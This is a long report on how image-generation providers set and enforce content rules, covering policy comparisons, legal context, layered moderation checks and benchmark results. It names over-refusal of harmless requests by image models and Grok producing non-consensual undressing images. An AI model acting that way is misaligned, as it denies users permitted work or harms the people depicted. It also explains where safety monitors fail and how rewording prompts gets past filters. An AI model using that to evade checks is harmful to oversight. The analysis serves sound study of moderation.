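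Age is probably the easiest thing to check. OpenAI estimates from behaviour and other signals whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, and adults wrongly placed in the teenage version can confirm their age through the company Persona. This matters for content suitable only for adults. Under the rules announced in October, for example, teenagers will get no practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. But an age check doesn't verify a user's claim to be making a film, since adults can lie about that as easily as teenagers can.

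Proof of profession is more relevant. A provider could offer vetted business access, in which a studio signs a contract, names the people who may use the model and accepts responsibility for what they make. The provider could keep records and end access if somebody abused it.

Such a scheme would favour people who already have a studio's backing. The 79,200 honest users in the example who couldn't pass the check would include students, hobbyists and anyone making a first film at home. Some, such as an exile drawing a comic about the government he fled, might have good reasons to remain anonymous. A provider should therefore treat a failure to verify as neutral, not as a sign of guilt.

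Verification also can't establish where the file will end up, only who the user is. An art director with a genuine contract can have a laptop stolen, and the thief can use any working forged prescription on it. Vetted access is a good reason to allow more realistic wounds or more disturbing scenes, where the main worry is who will see them. It is a much weaker reason to allow usable forgeries, and no reason to allow a nude of an actress who hasn't agreed to it.

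### Offering a different picture

In many cases the model doesn't need to decide whether the user is honest, because it can make a picture that gives an honest artist most of what she wanted and is useless outside the story. For example, it can draw a scrawl on the villain's wall or a banknote from an invented country.

OpenAI uses the term "safe generation" for cases where a prompt is designed to obtain a forbidden picture and the model produces a permitted one instead. In OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.5, this happened with more than three-quarters of such prompts. The prompts came from testers trying to break the rules, so the figure doesn't show how often an honest artist would have been content with the substitute.

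The model should tell the user what it has changed. Otherwise, a comic artist who asked for readable writing and got a scrawl may assume the model made a mistake and waste time rewording the prompt. An explanation also lets her propose a better alternative, such as a wall covered in newspaper cuttings. The explanation might help a malicious user a little by confirming where the limit is, but he would probably have guessed that from the picture.

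Substitution works less well when the forbidden part is the point of the request. If a man wants his colleague's real face on a murdered character, a stranger's face won't satisfy him, so offering one is in effect a refusal. He loses only the resemblance if all he needs is a character.

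## Where image providers draw the line today

Someone who asks for a picture of a bloodstained murder victim for a comic may get it from one company's model, a milder version from another's and an error message from a third. The companies' written rules are hard to compare because they forbid different kinds of things. Some forbid a subject outright, some forbid it except for purposes such as news or art, and some forbid harmful uses but restrict few subjects. Some companies also let business customers decide how strict the filters are. Most providers combine several of these approaches.

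### Banned subjects and permitted contexts

Banning a subject works best when no purpose would make the picture acceptable. OpenAI's Model Spec bans sexual content involving minors whatever the purpose. In an example from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher. The model should decline but can offer to write about the psychological and legal consequences without sexual detail. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, sexual content involving minors was the only subject the Spec classed as prohibited, and the model was not allowed to transform such material even if the user supplied it.

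For other subjects, a ban is predictable but crude. In March 2024, the image service Midjourney blocked pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump ahead of that year's US election. A block like this stops friendly cartoons of the two men as well as fake photographs of an arrest. Google's ban is narrower because it can allow cartoons. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, an undated guide for businesses that use Google's image model Imagen, lists a filter for photorealistic pictures of celebrities. This filter would still block a photorealistic picture of a film star eating lunch, which would do him very little harm.

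The celebrity filter doesn't protect a woman who isn't famous if her neighbour uploads her photograph. She has to rely on Google Cloud's image generation guidance, in which the company forbids all users to make content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery. Google Cloud also prohibits sexually explicit content, hate speech and content that promotes harassment.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 Spec, the model should not produce erotica, extreme gore, or scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex unless the context makes it appropriate, for example in science, history, news or art. The rule covers images, text and audio. It should therefore allow a Goya-style painting of mutilated bodies for an anti-war exhibition.

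The permitted contexts depend on the subject. For violent extremism, the Spec mentions news reporting, historical analysis and education, but not art. A director can't get a recruiting poster for a real terrorist group by explaining that it is for a film. In the Spec's example, the model refuses to write a pamphlet for the Islamic State group, and adding a disclaimer would not make the pamphlet acceptable. The model may quote a line of antisemitic propaganda to explain why it is harmful, provided it clearly identifies the line as propaganda. An equivalent picture might show a swastika flag in a museum case with a legible label, so the flag would still look like an exhibit if somebody copied the picture without its caption.

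Adobe's policy on violence and gore, which covers what users publish on its services, adds grades of severity. Adobe defines mild gore as minimal blood with no dead bodies. Moderate gore includes large amounts of blood on bodies and clothing, and surface wounds. Graphic gore means extensive blood, viscera or mutilated body parts, shown with some realism, "whether fictional or not". A picture of a soldier with a blood-soaked sleeve would count as moderate, and the bodies on Goya's tree would probably count as graphic. Users may not publish graphic gore in highly visible areas, such as those without a screen for mature content, but Adobe may hide such a picture instead of deleting it.

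Adobe is stricter about graphic violence, which is on its list of things it never permits. Its definition includes "staged or fictitious media" that shows death or serious injury in graphic detail. An invented victim usually justifies a violent scene, but here the artist has to rely on Adobe's exceptions for fine art, documentary, educational and newsworthy material.

### Harmful uses and adjustable filters

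OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, mostly forbid things people might do with the company's products, including threats, harassment, defamation, fraud and impersonation. No clause bans blood or adult nudity as a subject. One clause forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity".

A rule about uses needs fewer exceptions than a rule about subjects. The cartoon of a prime minister leading an army doesn't threaten or impersonate anyone, so OpenAI doesn't need an exemption for satire to allow it. But a rule about uses requires the model to predict what somebody will do with the picture. That is fairly easy for a forged prescription, but much harder for a realistic battle scene that could end up in a film or a false news report.

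Google leaves part of this judgement to its business customers. The Imagen guide describes settings for how aggressively to filter sensitive content and whether the model may generate people, faces and children. Customers must ask their Google account team to change certain thresholds. The guide warns that Imagen may not understand context well enough to make suitable pictures for every audience, and tells customers to check the results against their purpose. Relying on customers is sensible, because a publisher of surgical textbooks knows why it needs pictures of open wounds, and Google doesn't. But the publisher may know little about the people who use its app, and it has a commercial reason to refuse as little as possible.

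The filters depend on confidence scores in categories such as violence and sexual content. These scores measure how clearly a picture belongs in a category, not how severe it is. A slapstick punch in a cartoon could score high for violence because it is unmistakably a punch. Adobe's grades measure severity directly, but someone still has to decide where moderate gore becomes graphic.

Customers also choose how much they learn about a refusal. By default, if someone asks Imagen for four pictures and the filters block two, it returns only the other two. An optional setting adds an error message or a numerical code that identifies the category, such as violence or hate. One code covers "celebrity or child" and doesn't show which of the two the filter detected. The error message suggests rephrasing the prompt, which helps a user whose wording triggered the filter by accident but is also what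 someone trying to evade the filter would do.

### Three companies' rules compared

In the table, OpenAI's column combines its current usage policies with its October 2025 Spec. Google's column combines its two guides for businesses with its general policy on prohibited uses. The December 2024 version of that general policy lets Google make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Adobe's column covers publishing on its services and includes a rule for its stock-image marketplace from Adobe's *Content Policy*.

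| Subject | OpenAI | Google Cloud | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | No likeness without consent where viewers could take it as authentic | Filter for photorealistic celebrities; customers can switch off people and faces | No AI pictures for commercial use on Adobe Stock that refer to real people by name |
| Minors | No sexual content, whether or not AI made it | No sexual abuse or exploitation; pictures of children depend on settings or approval | Child abuse never allowed |
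| Adult nudity | Erotica only in suitable contexts; no non-consensual intimate content | No sexually explicit content | Not part of the violence policy |
| Gore | Extreme gore only in suitable contexts | Violence filter | Three grades, with graphic gore kept out of highly visible areas |
| Hate symbols | Allowed in critical or educational contexts; no hateful or extremist content | No hate speech; hate filter | No promotion of violence; the violence policy doesn't list symbols |
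| Political content | No campaigning, and no persuasion aimed at particular groups | Prompts can receive a politics score, but no filter category covers politics | Commentary on political events can count as newsworthy |
| Written exceptions | Science, history, news and art for erotica and gore; news, history and education for extremism | Education, documentary, science and art, at Google's discretion | Documentary, education, fine art and news |

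None of the three makes an explicit exception for satire. A satirist has to argue that the picture is art or political commentary, or that no rule forbids it.

The table also shows that rules on nudity mostly restrict sexual content. A life drawing is neither erotica nor sexually explicit, so OpenAI's and Google's written rules should allow it, but a filter for content that is "sexual in nature" may still block it by mistake.

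Small differences in a policy's wording can change which images it covers. xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 forbade depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". A year later Grok was putting women into bikinis without their consent, and a bikini picture isn't obviously pornographic. X's later restriction covered revealing clothing on real people, which is much closer to what the women had complained about.

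### The March 2025 image launch

OpenAI's current approach to images largely dates from 25 March 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), the model could make photorealistic images, transform uploaded ones and reliably include text. All three abilities are as useful to forgers as to designers, but OpenAI relaxed many of its content rules at the same time.

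Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained why on her blog, reservoirsamples. She described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. She thought AI company employees shouldn't decide what everybody else may create, partly because users kept finding good uses the staff had never imagined. She also criticised the habit of asking whether better memes are worth having if someone could use them to hurt people. In her view, people who ask this expect small everyday pleasures to outweigh hypothetical worst cases, and overlook the pictures and ideas that refusals prevent.

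This is a good argument about requests that merely make the staff uncomfortable. Jang wrote that the model used to refuse to make a person heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, and that these refusals implied that being heavy or looking Asian was offensive. OpenAI's staff tried to ask whether their discomfort came from their own preferences or from a real potential for harm. As with artistic merit, offence alone is a weak reason to refuse a picture.

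The same edit can still hurt someone, for example if a pupil makes a classmate look heavier to mock her. OpenAI's current usage policies forbid shaming or stigmatising the body type or appearance of minors. This prohibits the pupil's use without banning the edit for everyone.

Jang's argument is weaker for realistic pictures of real people. The worst case was no longer hypothetical nine months later, when Grok began publicly generating images that undressed women. Users also lose less when a provider refuses, because they can usually make the same joke with a cartoon or an invented face. Jang relied on the opt-out list to protect public figures, and on continued improvements in detecting harmful misuse to handle swastikas. The safety of allowing swastikas in a history lesson therefore depends on how reliably providers can detect that misuse.

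She made an exception for minors, for whom OpenAI chose tighter restrictions whenever a decision affected them. OpenAI (2025) added in the system card for the launch that it would try to stop users it believed were under 18 from creating some kinds of age-inappropriate images.

OpenAI's record of changes to its usage policies mentions an earlier move to an "outcomes-based approach", in October 2022. Jang's account suggests that the image model's behaviour had lagged behind, probably because a rule about outcomes is easier to write than to build into a filter. Later in 2025, OpenAI made a similar change to how it trained ChatGPT's answers. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display, who could be planning a celebration or building explosives. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that is still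 safe, instead of choosing between full help and refusal based on the request.

### What remains in late 2026

The Model Spec that OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 still emphasises minimising harm. Newsroom America summarises this principle as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. The principle therefore still combines fixed bans with judgement about particular cases.

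The treatment of gore and hate symbols has probably changed little. Mowshowitz compared the old and new Specs and found the same red lines, which are OpenAI's highest-level commitments. He thought the two documents were similar in philosophy and practice. However, OpenAI adjusted some of the model's default behaviour, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

The 2025 Spec gave the bans on hateful and extremist content "root" authority, so no instruction from a user, a developer or OpenAI's own system messages could override them. It gave the rule on erotica and gore "system" authority, which let OpenAI vary the rule between products or by a user's age. OpenAI wrote at the time that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings while keeping a hard line against sexual deepfakes.

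According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 Spec has a new provision that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating a task or acting indirectly. This matters for images because ChatGPT passes requests to an image tool. It presumably shouldn't turn a threat against a colleague into an innocent-sounding prompt and let the tool draw it.

OpenAI's rules on real people have become more complicated than Jang's opt-out. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, still let public figures opt out with a form, but it also required users to get explicit consent before editing a picture of any real person. A satirist could name a president in a prompt but could not upload a photograph of him to edit without his consent. The current usage policies also require a person's consent, whether or not they are famous, whenever their likeness could confuse viewers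 about what is authentic.

These rules make the opt-out list less useful. A politician no longer needs it to object to a convincing fake, because the usage policies already forbid fakes made without her consent. If OpenAI still honours the list as it did in 2025, the list's main remaining effect is to block cartoons and other plainly invented scenes, which are the pictures of public figures that OpenAI has least reason to block.

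Protection for minors has grown the most. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists clearer protections for children and teenagers among its changes, and mentions no change to the rules on art, satire or likeness. The policies now forbid using OpenAI's products to expose minors to graphic sexual or violent content, so a picture could be acceptable for an adult but not for a 15-year-old.

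### Private rules and the law

A company's rules can be much stricter than the law because the First Amendment restrains American governments, not private companies, and because users agree to a provider's terms before they use its model. The U.S. Supreme Court also reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a social media company's choices about which posts to show can be protected expression. It is less clear whether that reasoning applies to a company that generates images on request. Providers must still obey other laws, including those on consumer protection and discrimination.

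OpenAI's artistic exception resembles the standard in *Sharpe* more than the one in *Miller*, since an artistic context is enough and the work needn't have serious value. But sensitive content must also be "appropriate" in that context, which leaves the model more discretion than a Canadian judge had. Google's policy allows exceptions but doesn't promise them, so the decision stays with Google. All three companies restrict gore, which American obscenity law doesn't cover. Google's ban on sexually explicit content also excludes much lawful adult pornography.

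Adobe's exception for news requires an image's purpose to be relevant to a newsworthy event. This is close to the first half of the *Shulman* test, which required the published facts to be logically related to the event. Adobe's definition leaves out the second half, whether the intrusion is out of proportion, and that omission matters for photographs of real victims. OpenAI's exception for news makes sense for labelled illustrations, but it shouldn't justify a generated picture that looks like a press photograph.

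The likeness rule is OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the law of satire. Like the Supreme Court in *Hustler v. Falwell*, it distinguishes between jokes viewers might believe and jokes they wouldn't. But Falwell would have had to prove a knowing or reckless falsehood, whereas OpenAI can refuse a confusing picture without that proof. O'Brien's photorealistic picture of Trump endorsing Governor Green is no longer subject to Hawaii's labelling law, but it probably breaks OpenAI's policy unless both men consent.

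OpenAI's ban on political campaigning departs even further from the law. A government could hardly forbid people to make campaign posters, and judges wouldn't let California and Hawaii impose even labelling rules on satirists. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it is meant for a broad audience, but not posts designed to exploit the economic anxieties of young British adults. The Spec adds that the usage policies also rule out campaigning. For pictures, this means that a voter may ask for a flattering poster of a candidate, but the candidate's campaign may not ask for the same poster. The ban at least avoids the bias that troubled Judge Mendez, since it applies to flattering campaign pictures as well as cruel ones.

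A provider's rules can also be looser than the law, allowing a picture that the user can't lawfully publish without taking a further step. OpenAI warns that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". A European company that makes a satirical deepfake with OpenAI's permission must still disclose that the image is artificial. Providers don't have this freedom where the law applies to making the picture, as it does with child sexual abuse material and, for now, with nudification in Minnesota.

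### Too strict or too loose

People who object to private censorship can accept that all this is lawful and still think it is a problem. If a handful of companies own the best image models and adopt similar rules, an artist may find that no good tool will make a particular lawful picture, and she can't vote those companies out. The usual reply, that she can draw it herself, doesn't help people who need the model because they can't draw.

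Unpredictable rules make this worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reports that after the 2025 launch OpenAI blocked artists' names in prompts but allowed the styles of studios. ChatGPT still sometimes refused to make pictures in the style of the animation studio Ghibli, citing copyright. A user who is refused can't tell whether the rules forbid the picture or the model made a mistake. Under OpenAI's usage policies, users can appeal if they think the company enforced a policy wrongly, but few will do so over a single cartoon.

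Critics on the other side suspect that providers loosen their rules for commercial or political reasons. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI changed its policy while xAI was offering an image model with very few restrictions and AI companies were under pressure in the United States to be "less woke". Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards and thought this unfair to the work behind the new policy. Competition may well have played a part, but letting someone make a figure heavier was an improvement even if OpenAI did it to keep up with xAI.

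Mowshowitz thinks that in the 2026 Spec, OpenAI puts less emphasis than before on preventing physical harm when it explains what its highest-authority rules are for, and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. He calls this a bad change, though most of the key elements remain. The loss may be smaller for pictures than for advice about weapons, because many of the worst injuries from pictures are to people's privacy. But legality is a poor guide to harm when the law is incomplete. An American company that relied on the Take It Down Act's definition of an intimate picture would not have objected to Grok's bikini pictures.

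Critics of censorship have the better case about gore, nonsexual nudity, and symbols in historical settings, where a refusal often prevents nothing worse than offence. Safety concerns outweigh their objections for photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. OpenAI's current rules broadly follow this division, except for the campaigning ban, which blocks some harmless pictures because of who wants them.

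### Licences for downloadable models

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can change a rule overnight and check the next request against it. Once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer doesn't see the prompts and can't withdraw the copy, so the developer sets its rules in a licence.

Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022 under the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which forbids using the model to exploit minors, to harass or defame people, or to spread verifiably false information in order to harm others. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version, has to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Like OpenAI's rules, these restrict how the model is used, and none of them bans gore or adult nudity.

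Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, released the open-weight version of its editing model FLUX.1 Kontext in June 2025 under a non-commercial licence that required users to run content filters or review the results by hand. The company supplied filters with the code, but someone running the model on a private computer can leave them out without the company being able to tell.

A licence is easier to enforce against businesses. A website that sells pictures made with an open-weight model has a name, an address and a bank account, so the developer can find out what it is doing, revoke the licence and sue if it carries on. The site can also add its own filters and terms, which in practice makes it the provider. OpenAI now requires services to get approval before they give third parties direct access to its hosted models. An open-weight developer has no comparable control, because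 anyone can set up such a service without asking.

The limits of licences also help to explain why OpenAI prohibits using its models' output to train substitutes for them. OpenAI argues that training on its output can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying it, but the safety argument is sound for image models. If someone trained an open-weight model on a hosted model's most convincing pictures, the new model might learn the realism without the refusals.

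A developer's most effective decisions come before release, when it chooses the training data and tests what the model can do. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training pictures. Users complained about the results, and the company relaxed the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later because the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Filtering makes fake nudes harder to produce, but it also affects life drawing and pictures of people on a beach. Its effect can also be reversed, since anyone with enough suitable pictures can train the missing ability back in.

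## How the rules are enforced and how often they err

On a hosted model, software applies the rules, usually within seconds and without anyone looking at the request. It sometimes lets through images the rules forbid and sometimes blocks images they allow, an error researchers call over-refusal.

### One request, four checks

Suppose a comic artist, with her brother's consent, uploads his photograph and asks ChatGPT to draw him as a soldier bleeding in a trench. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published in September 2026, describes the checks such a request goes through.

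First, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies before anything reaches the image model. It receives the artist's words, so it can take into account a stated purpose, such as a graphic novel, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much of the earlier conversation it receives.

Next, image classifiers check whether the uploaded photograph is forbidden, and a further analysis examines the photograph and prompt together to catch malicious edits. Either may seem harmless alone: a holiday snapshot is harmless, and so is "remove the jacket" if the upload shows a mannequin. Software can detect that this upload shows a man and that the edit adds blood, but not that he agreed to it.

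Next, the monitor, a reasoning model, judges the artist's intent from whatever ChatGPT has passed to the image tool.

Finally, the monitor inspects the finished drawing. It can check only at this stage how much blood there is, whether the brother is recognisable and whether the result looks like a photograph. It can't account for a caption that somebody adds to the file later.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous model, Images 2.0, shows how much this last check adds. In a test with prompts designed to break the rules, the model generated 3,112 pictures, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them violated policy. Checking only the prompts would have caught 77.2% of the 685, and checking only the images would have caught 87.3%. Together, the two checks caught 96.1%. The prompt check alone would have missed 156 of the violating pictures, and the image check caught 129 of those.

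Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* that early versions of Stable Diffusion could also produce harmful pictures from prompts that looked safe. Software that rewrote prompts without checking the resulting pictures changed some harmless prompts unnecessarily. When the software could check each picture and revise the prompt up to three times, the share of pictures that classifiers flagged as inappropriate fell from 38% to 31%.

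After a study of how harms arose in actual use, OpenAI moved from matching categories to judging likely harm, which also changes what counts as a failure. A list of visual categories would probably flag the soldier for his blood and could easily miss a neat forged prescription. Judging likely harm should allow the soldier and catch the prescription. But outsiders will find this harder to verify, because people can agree much more easily on whether a picture contains blood than on whether it is likely to hurt anyone.

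### What OpenAI's test found

OpenAI tested the whole Images 2.5 system on prompts it had written to obtain forbidden pictures. With the version called Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts produced an acceptable picture, the system blocked 21.9%, and the remaining 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden picture. Images 2.0 failed on 1.64% of the same prompts, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The table gives Sunburst's results for some of the categories.

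| Subject of the prompts | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other, including religious satire and compromising pictures of real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |

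The system usually found an acceptable answer to a violent prompt but rarely to a sexual one. This is roughly what we would expect if violence is mostly a matter of how a picture shows its subject. If someone asks for a disembowelled soldier, a model can show a soldier lying under a blanket, and the picture is still about war. Someone who asks for an explicit sex scene mostly wants the explicitness, so removing it leaves little of what they asked for.

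But the difference could also come from OpenAI's rules, which allow a good deal of violence and very little sex, or from how explicit the test prompts were. The test also doesn't measure whether an acceptable picture matched its prompt, so a model that answered every request for gore with an unrelated, harmless picture would have scored 100%.

Earlier systems seem to have relied more on refusal. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found that most of GPT-5's harmless results came from refusing. By April 2026, OpenAI had trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn hostile requests into acceptable pictures. In the test, 6.7% of the pictures this mode generated violated policy, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. However, later checks caught only 87.5% of the thinking mode's violations, probably because the remaining violations were less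 obvious. In either mode, about 0.8% or 0.9% of all pictures violated policy and passed the checks.

Some categories are small. The extremism percentages for the three models OpenAI compared are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, and a model with no failures in 39 attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

OpenAI includes religious satire among the things its system should guard against, but its usage policies don't ban it. Perhaps the test covers only satire that attacks believers, but if the checks treat any cartoon of a cardinal as a hazard, they are stricter than the written rules.

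The card gives no over-refusal rate. OpenAI wrote all the test prompts to break its rules, so a system that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

### Why most blocks could be mistakes

An example with assumed numbers shows why the missing rate matters. Suppose people send an image model 3 billion requests a week and 0.1% of them, or 3 million, are malicious. (OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week, but one request can produce several.) Suppose also the malicious requests turn out as they did in OpenAI's test, and the checks wrongly block 1% of honest requests, which is only a guess.

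The model would then show about 33,000 forbidden pictures a week and correctly block 657,000 requests. It would also block 30 million honest requests, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct. The result depends heavily on the guess:

| Honest requests wrongly blocked | Number a week | Share of all blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 million | 0.4% |
| 1% | 30 million | 2% |
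| 0.1% | 3 million | 18% |
| 0.01% | 300,000 | 69% |

For half of the blocks to be correct, the checks could wrongly block only about one honest request in 4,600. The table's figures also depend on the checks getting better at recognising honest requests without missing more malicious ones. A provider that just loosened its filters would block fewer honest users but show more forbidden pictures.

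The 33,000 figure is also uncertain, because ordinary malicious users may be less skilful than OpenAI's testers but can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, someone who tried 63 times would have an about even chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. Providers therefore have good reason to look for repeated attempts as well as judge each request.

If only 2% of blocks are correct, blocking may still be worthwhile when it prevents serious enough harm, but a block would be very weak evidence that the user meant harm. The mistakes would also be spread unevenly, and most users might never notice the filter while war artists, nurses and sex educators ran into it every week.

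The same effect appears in real data. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had AI models apply the rules of the social network Bluesky to posts containing text and pictures. On 1,000 posts that the platform had already labelled, human annotators judged 87% or 88% of the posts flagged by each of the four main models to be unsafe. On 1,000 random posts, of which only 2.7% were unsafe, the figure fell to between 31% and 55%. The models and rules were the same, but the random sample contained far more harmless posts that could be wrongly flagged.

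### How often models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal varies widely between models. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested each image model on up to 1,800 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A language model wrote the prompts, and the researchers kept those that another model tended to refuse. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused 2.0% on average. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused 18.5% through the developer interface and 51.7% through ChatGPT. These models are now old, and the researchers chose prompts likely to provoke refusals, so none of these rates can replace the 1% in the example.

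In general, the models that responded more safely to harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones (the rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 means identical rankings). But this trade-off isn't fixed. Through the developer interface, DALL-E 3 refused fewer harmless prompts than Google's Imagen 3 (29.1%) or Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1-Pro (35.9%), and responded safely to more harmful ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to DALL-E 3's text filter, which uses a language model and so presumably relies less on alarming words.

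Some refusals did not improve safety. A harmless prompt for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes was refused, but the matching harmful prompt, for a meeting in a dim warehouse where people chart the same routes, was accepted.

Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the harmless prompts to sound less alarming. In the illegal activities category, this cut Imagen 3's refusals from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. An artist would get a picture more often, but usually not the one she asked for.

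Evidence on newer models is more anecdotal. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which covers AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a game about escaping from a mental hospital. Across the models tested, some refusals disappeared when the testers tried again, and others when they added that the content was fictitious. A refusal that disappears on a second attempt can't have reflected a firm judgement about the request.

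Filters on uploaded pictures have similar problems. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) had general-purpose models predict how people would feel about pictures, many of them from standard collections used in psychology. GPT-4.1 blocked only sexually explicit pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked injuries, corpses and predators eating their prey, so the same filter might block a wildlife illustrator's photograph of a lion and a dead zebra.

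### Harm that the checks miss

Moderation tools also miss many harmful pictures. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had eight people label 1,500 images from open-weight models, then ran three available tools on them. OpenAI's moderation tool for developers, which is not the monitor in ChatGPT, found 30.4% of the sexual pictures and 68.6% of the violent ones. When it flagged a picture as sexual, it was right 98.2% of the time.

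The low figure for sexual pictures mostly reflects the tool's threshold. The tool generally scored sexual pictures higher than harmless ones, so a lower threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. It has no specific category for hate speech or stereotypes and did no better than chance on them, so no threshold would have helped there. Amazon's tool was never wrong when it flagged hate speech, but it found only 6.8% of it.

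Forged records and persuasive posters are difficult for another reason, which is that the danger comes from how they are used. Zhu and colleagues tested dedicated safety detectors on 500 harmful pictures of this kind, and the detectors caught between 1.6% and 44% of them. GPT-5.4 caught 62.6% when it applied a general safety policy.

It caught 90.8% when the researchers split the judgement into smaller questions. For each way a picture could be useful for harm, the model checked whether the relevant content was there, whether the harm was substantial, and whether the picture helped cause it. It then checked for context that neutralised the harm, which presumably includes a large void mark across a banknote. These questions are much closer to the tests in earlier sections than a score for gore is.

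The method produced no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds. This is encouraging, but the test is too small to show that the method is accurate enough for a large service. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and in the example a rate of 1% led to 30 million wrong blocks a week.

Sometimes no single picture reveals the harm. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three pictures showing scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest suicide by overdose. Four commercial moderation services caught only 10% to 30% of such sets, even when the pictures were combined into one image. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94%, but it accepted only 67% of the harmless sets. A model the researchers trained for the task correctly classified more than 90% of both kinds.

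A check that examines one finished picture at a time would miss a harmful sequence requested panel by panel. It could also wrongly flag the axe scene in Goya's *Disasters of War*, which looks worse without the plate before it. Checking the whole sequence would help with both problems, though Claude's results suggest that a model with more context may also infer sinister stories that aren't there.

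### Can a model apply an exception?

An exception for art or news is useful only if the software can apply it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this by giving them the same picture under different written policies. For example, a nude painting passes a social media policy with an exception for art but fails a family policy that bans all nudity. The test has 2,000 cases based on 265 pictures and 28 policies, some with exceptions for art, news, history or medicine.

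The main score counts a model as correct only if it blocks the picture under one policy and allows it under the other. Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, while random guessing would score about 25. The specialised guard models scored between 1.6 and 10.5, below chance, because they mostly gave the same answer whatever the policy. A fairly small model that the researchers trained on matched pairs scored 72.1, so much of this failure looks fixable.

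Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model treats artists fairly. The researchers define the artistic context as a "recognized work of art", such as an oil painting or a sculpture, typically with aesthetic or historical value. A model could apply this definition correctly and still block a new style that no museum has recognized. Adobe's exception had the same problem.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models tend to stick to the policy they learned in training. One marked a museum's revolver as unsafe under a policy that expressly allowed weapons in museum exhibits. A provider that added a museum exception to its written rules might therefore see no change in what its filter blocked.

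Detailed rules help more capable models. Bluesky's policy is about 3,000 words long and includes guidelines on protected expression such as satire. Majumdar and colleagues found that models given only short descriptions of each label flagged far too many random posts, and that adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number flagged.

But two models with the same full policy still disagreed about some posts. When they disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, the model that called it rude tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and the model that called it safe tended to cite the exceptions. People would probably disagree in the same way about whether a cruel joke is satire. A provider can write a clearer exception, but some cases will still depend on which model or reviewer reads them.

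### What provenance data can prove

None of these checks applies once a picture leaves the provider's system. Provenance data is supposed to help people who come across the picture later. OpenAI uses two kinds. C2PA, an industry standard for metadata, attaches a signed record of the picture's origin to the file. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, hides a watermark in the picture that people can't see but software can detect.

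A valid C2PA record is good evidence of which tool made the file and that nobody has altered it since. A SynthID mark is good evidence that an AI tool using SynthID produced or edited the picture. Like New Mexico's label, neither shows whether AI invented the scene or only retouched it, or whether the people in it consented.

The absence of a mark proves even less. Many websites strip the metadata from uploaded pictures, and taking a screenshot also removes it. The watermark is more durable because it is part of the picture, but heavy editing or redrawing by another model can damage it. Someone running an open-weight model can leave out both.

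Viewers can then use software that looks for traces of AI generation, but it may fail on extreme images, where they need it most. Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that one detector trained on harmless pictures gave safe generated images an average score of 87.6%, but gave extremely violent, sexual or hateful ones 79.9%. A version trained on more varied pictures from social media scored 97.3% on the extreme images, so better training data may solve much of the problem.

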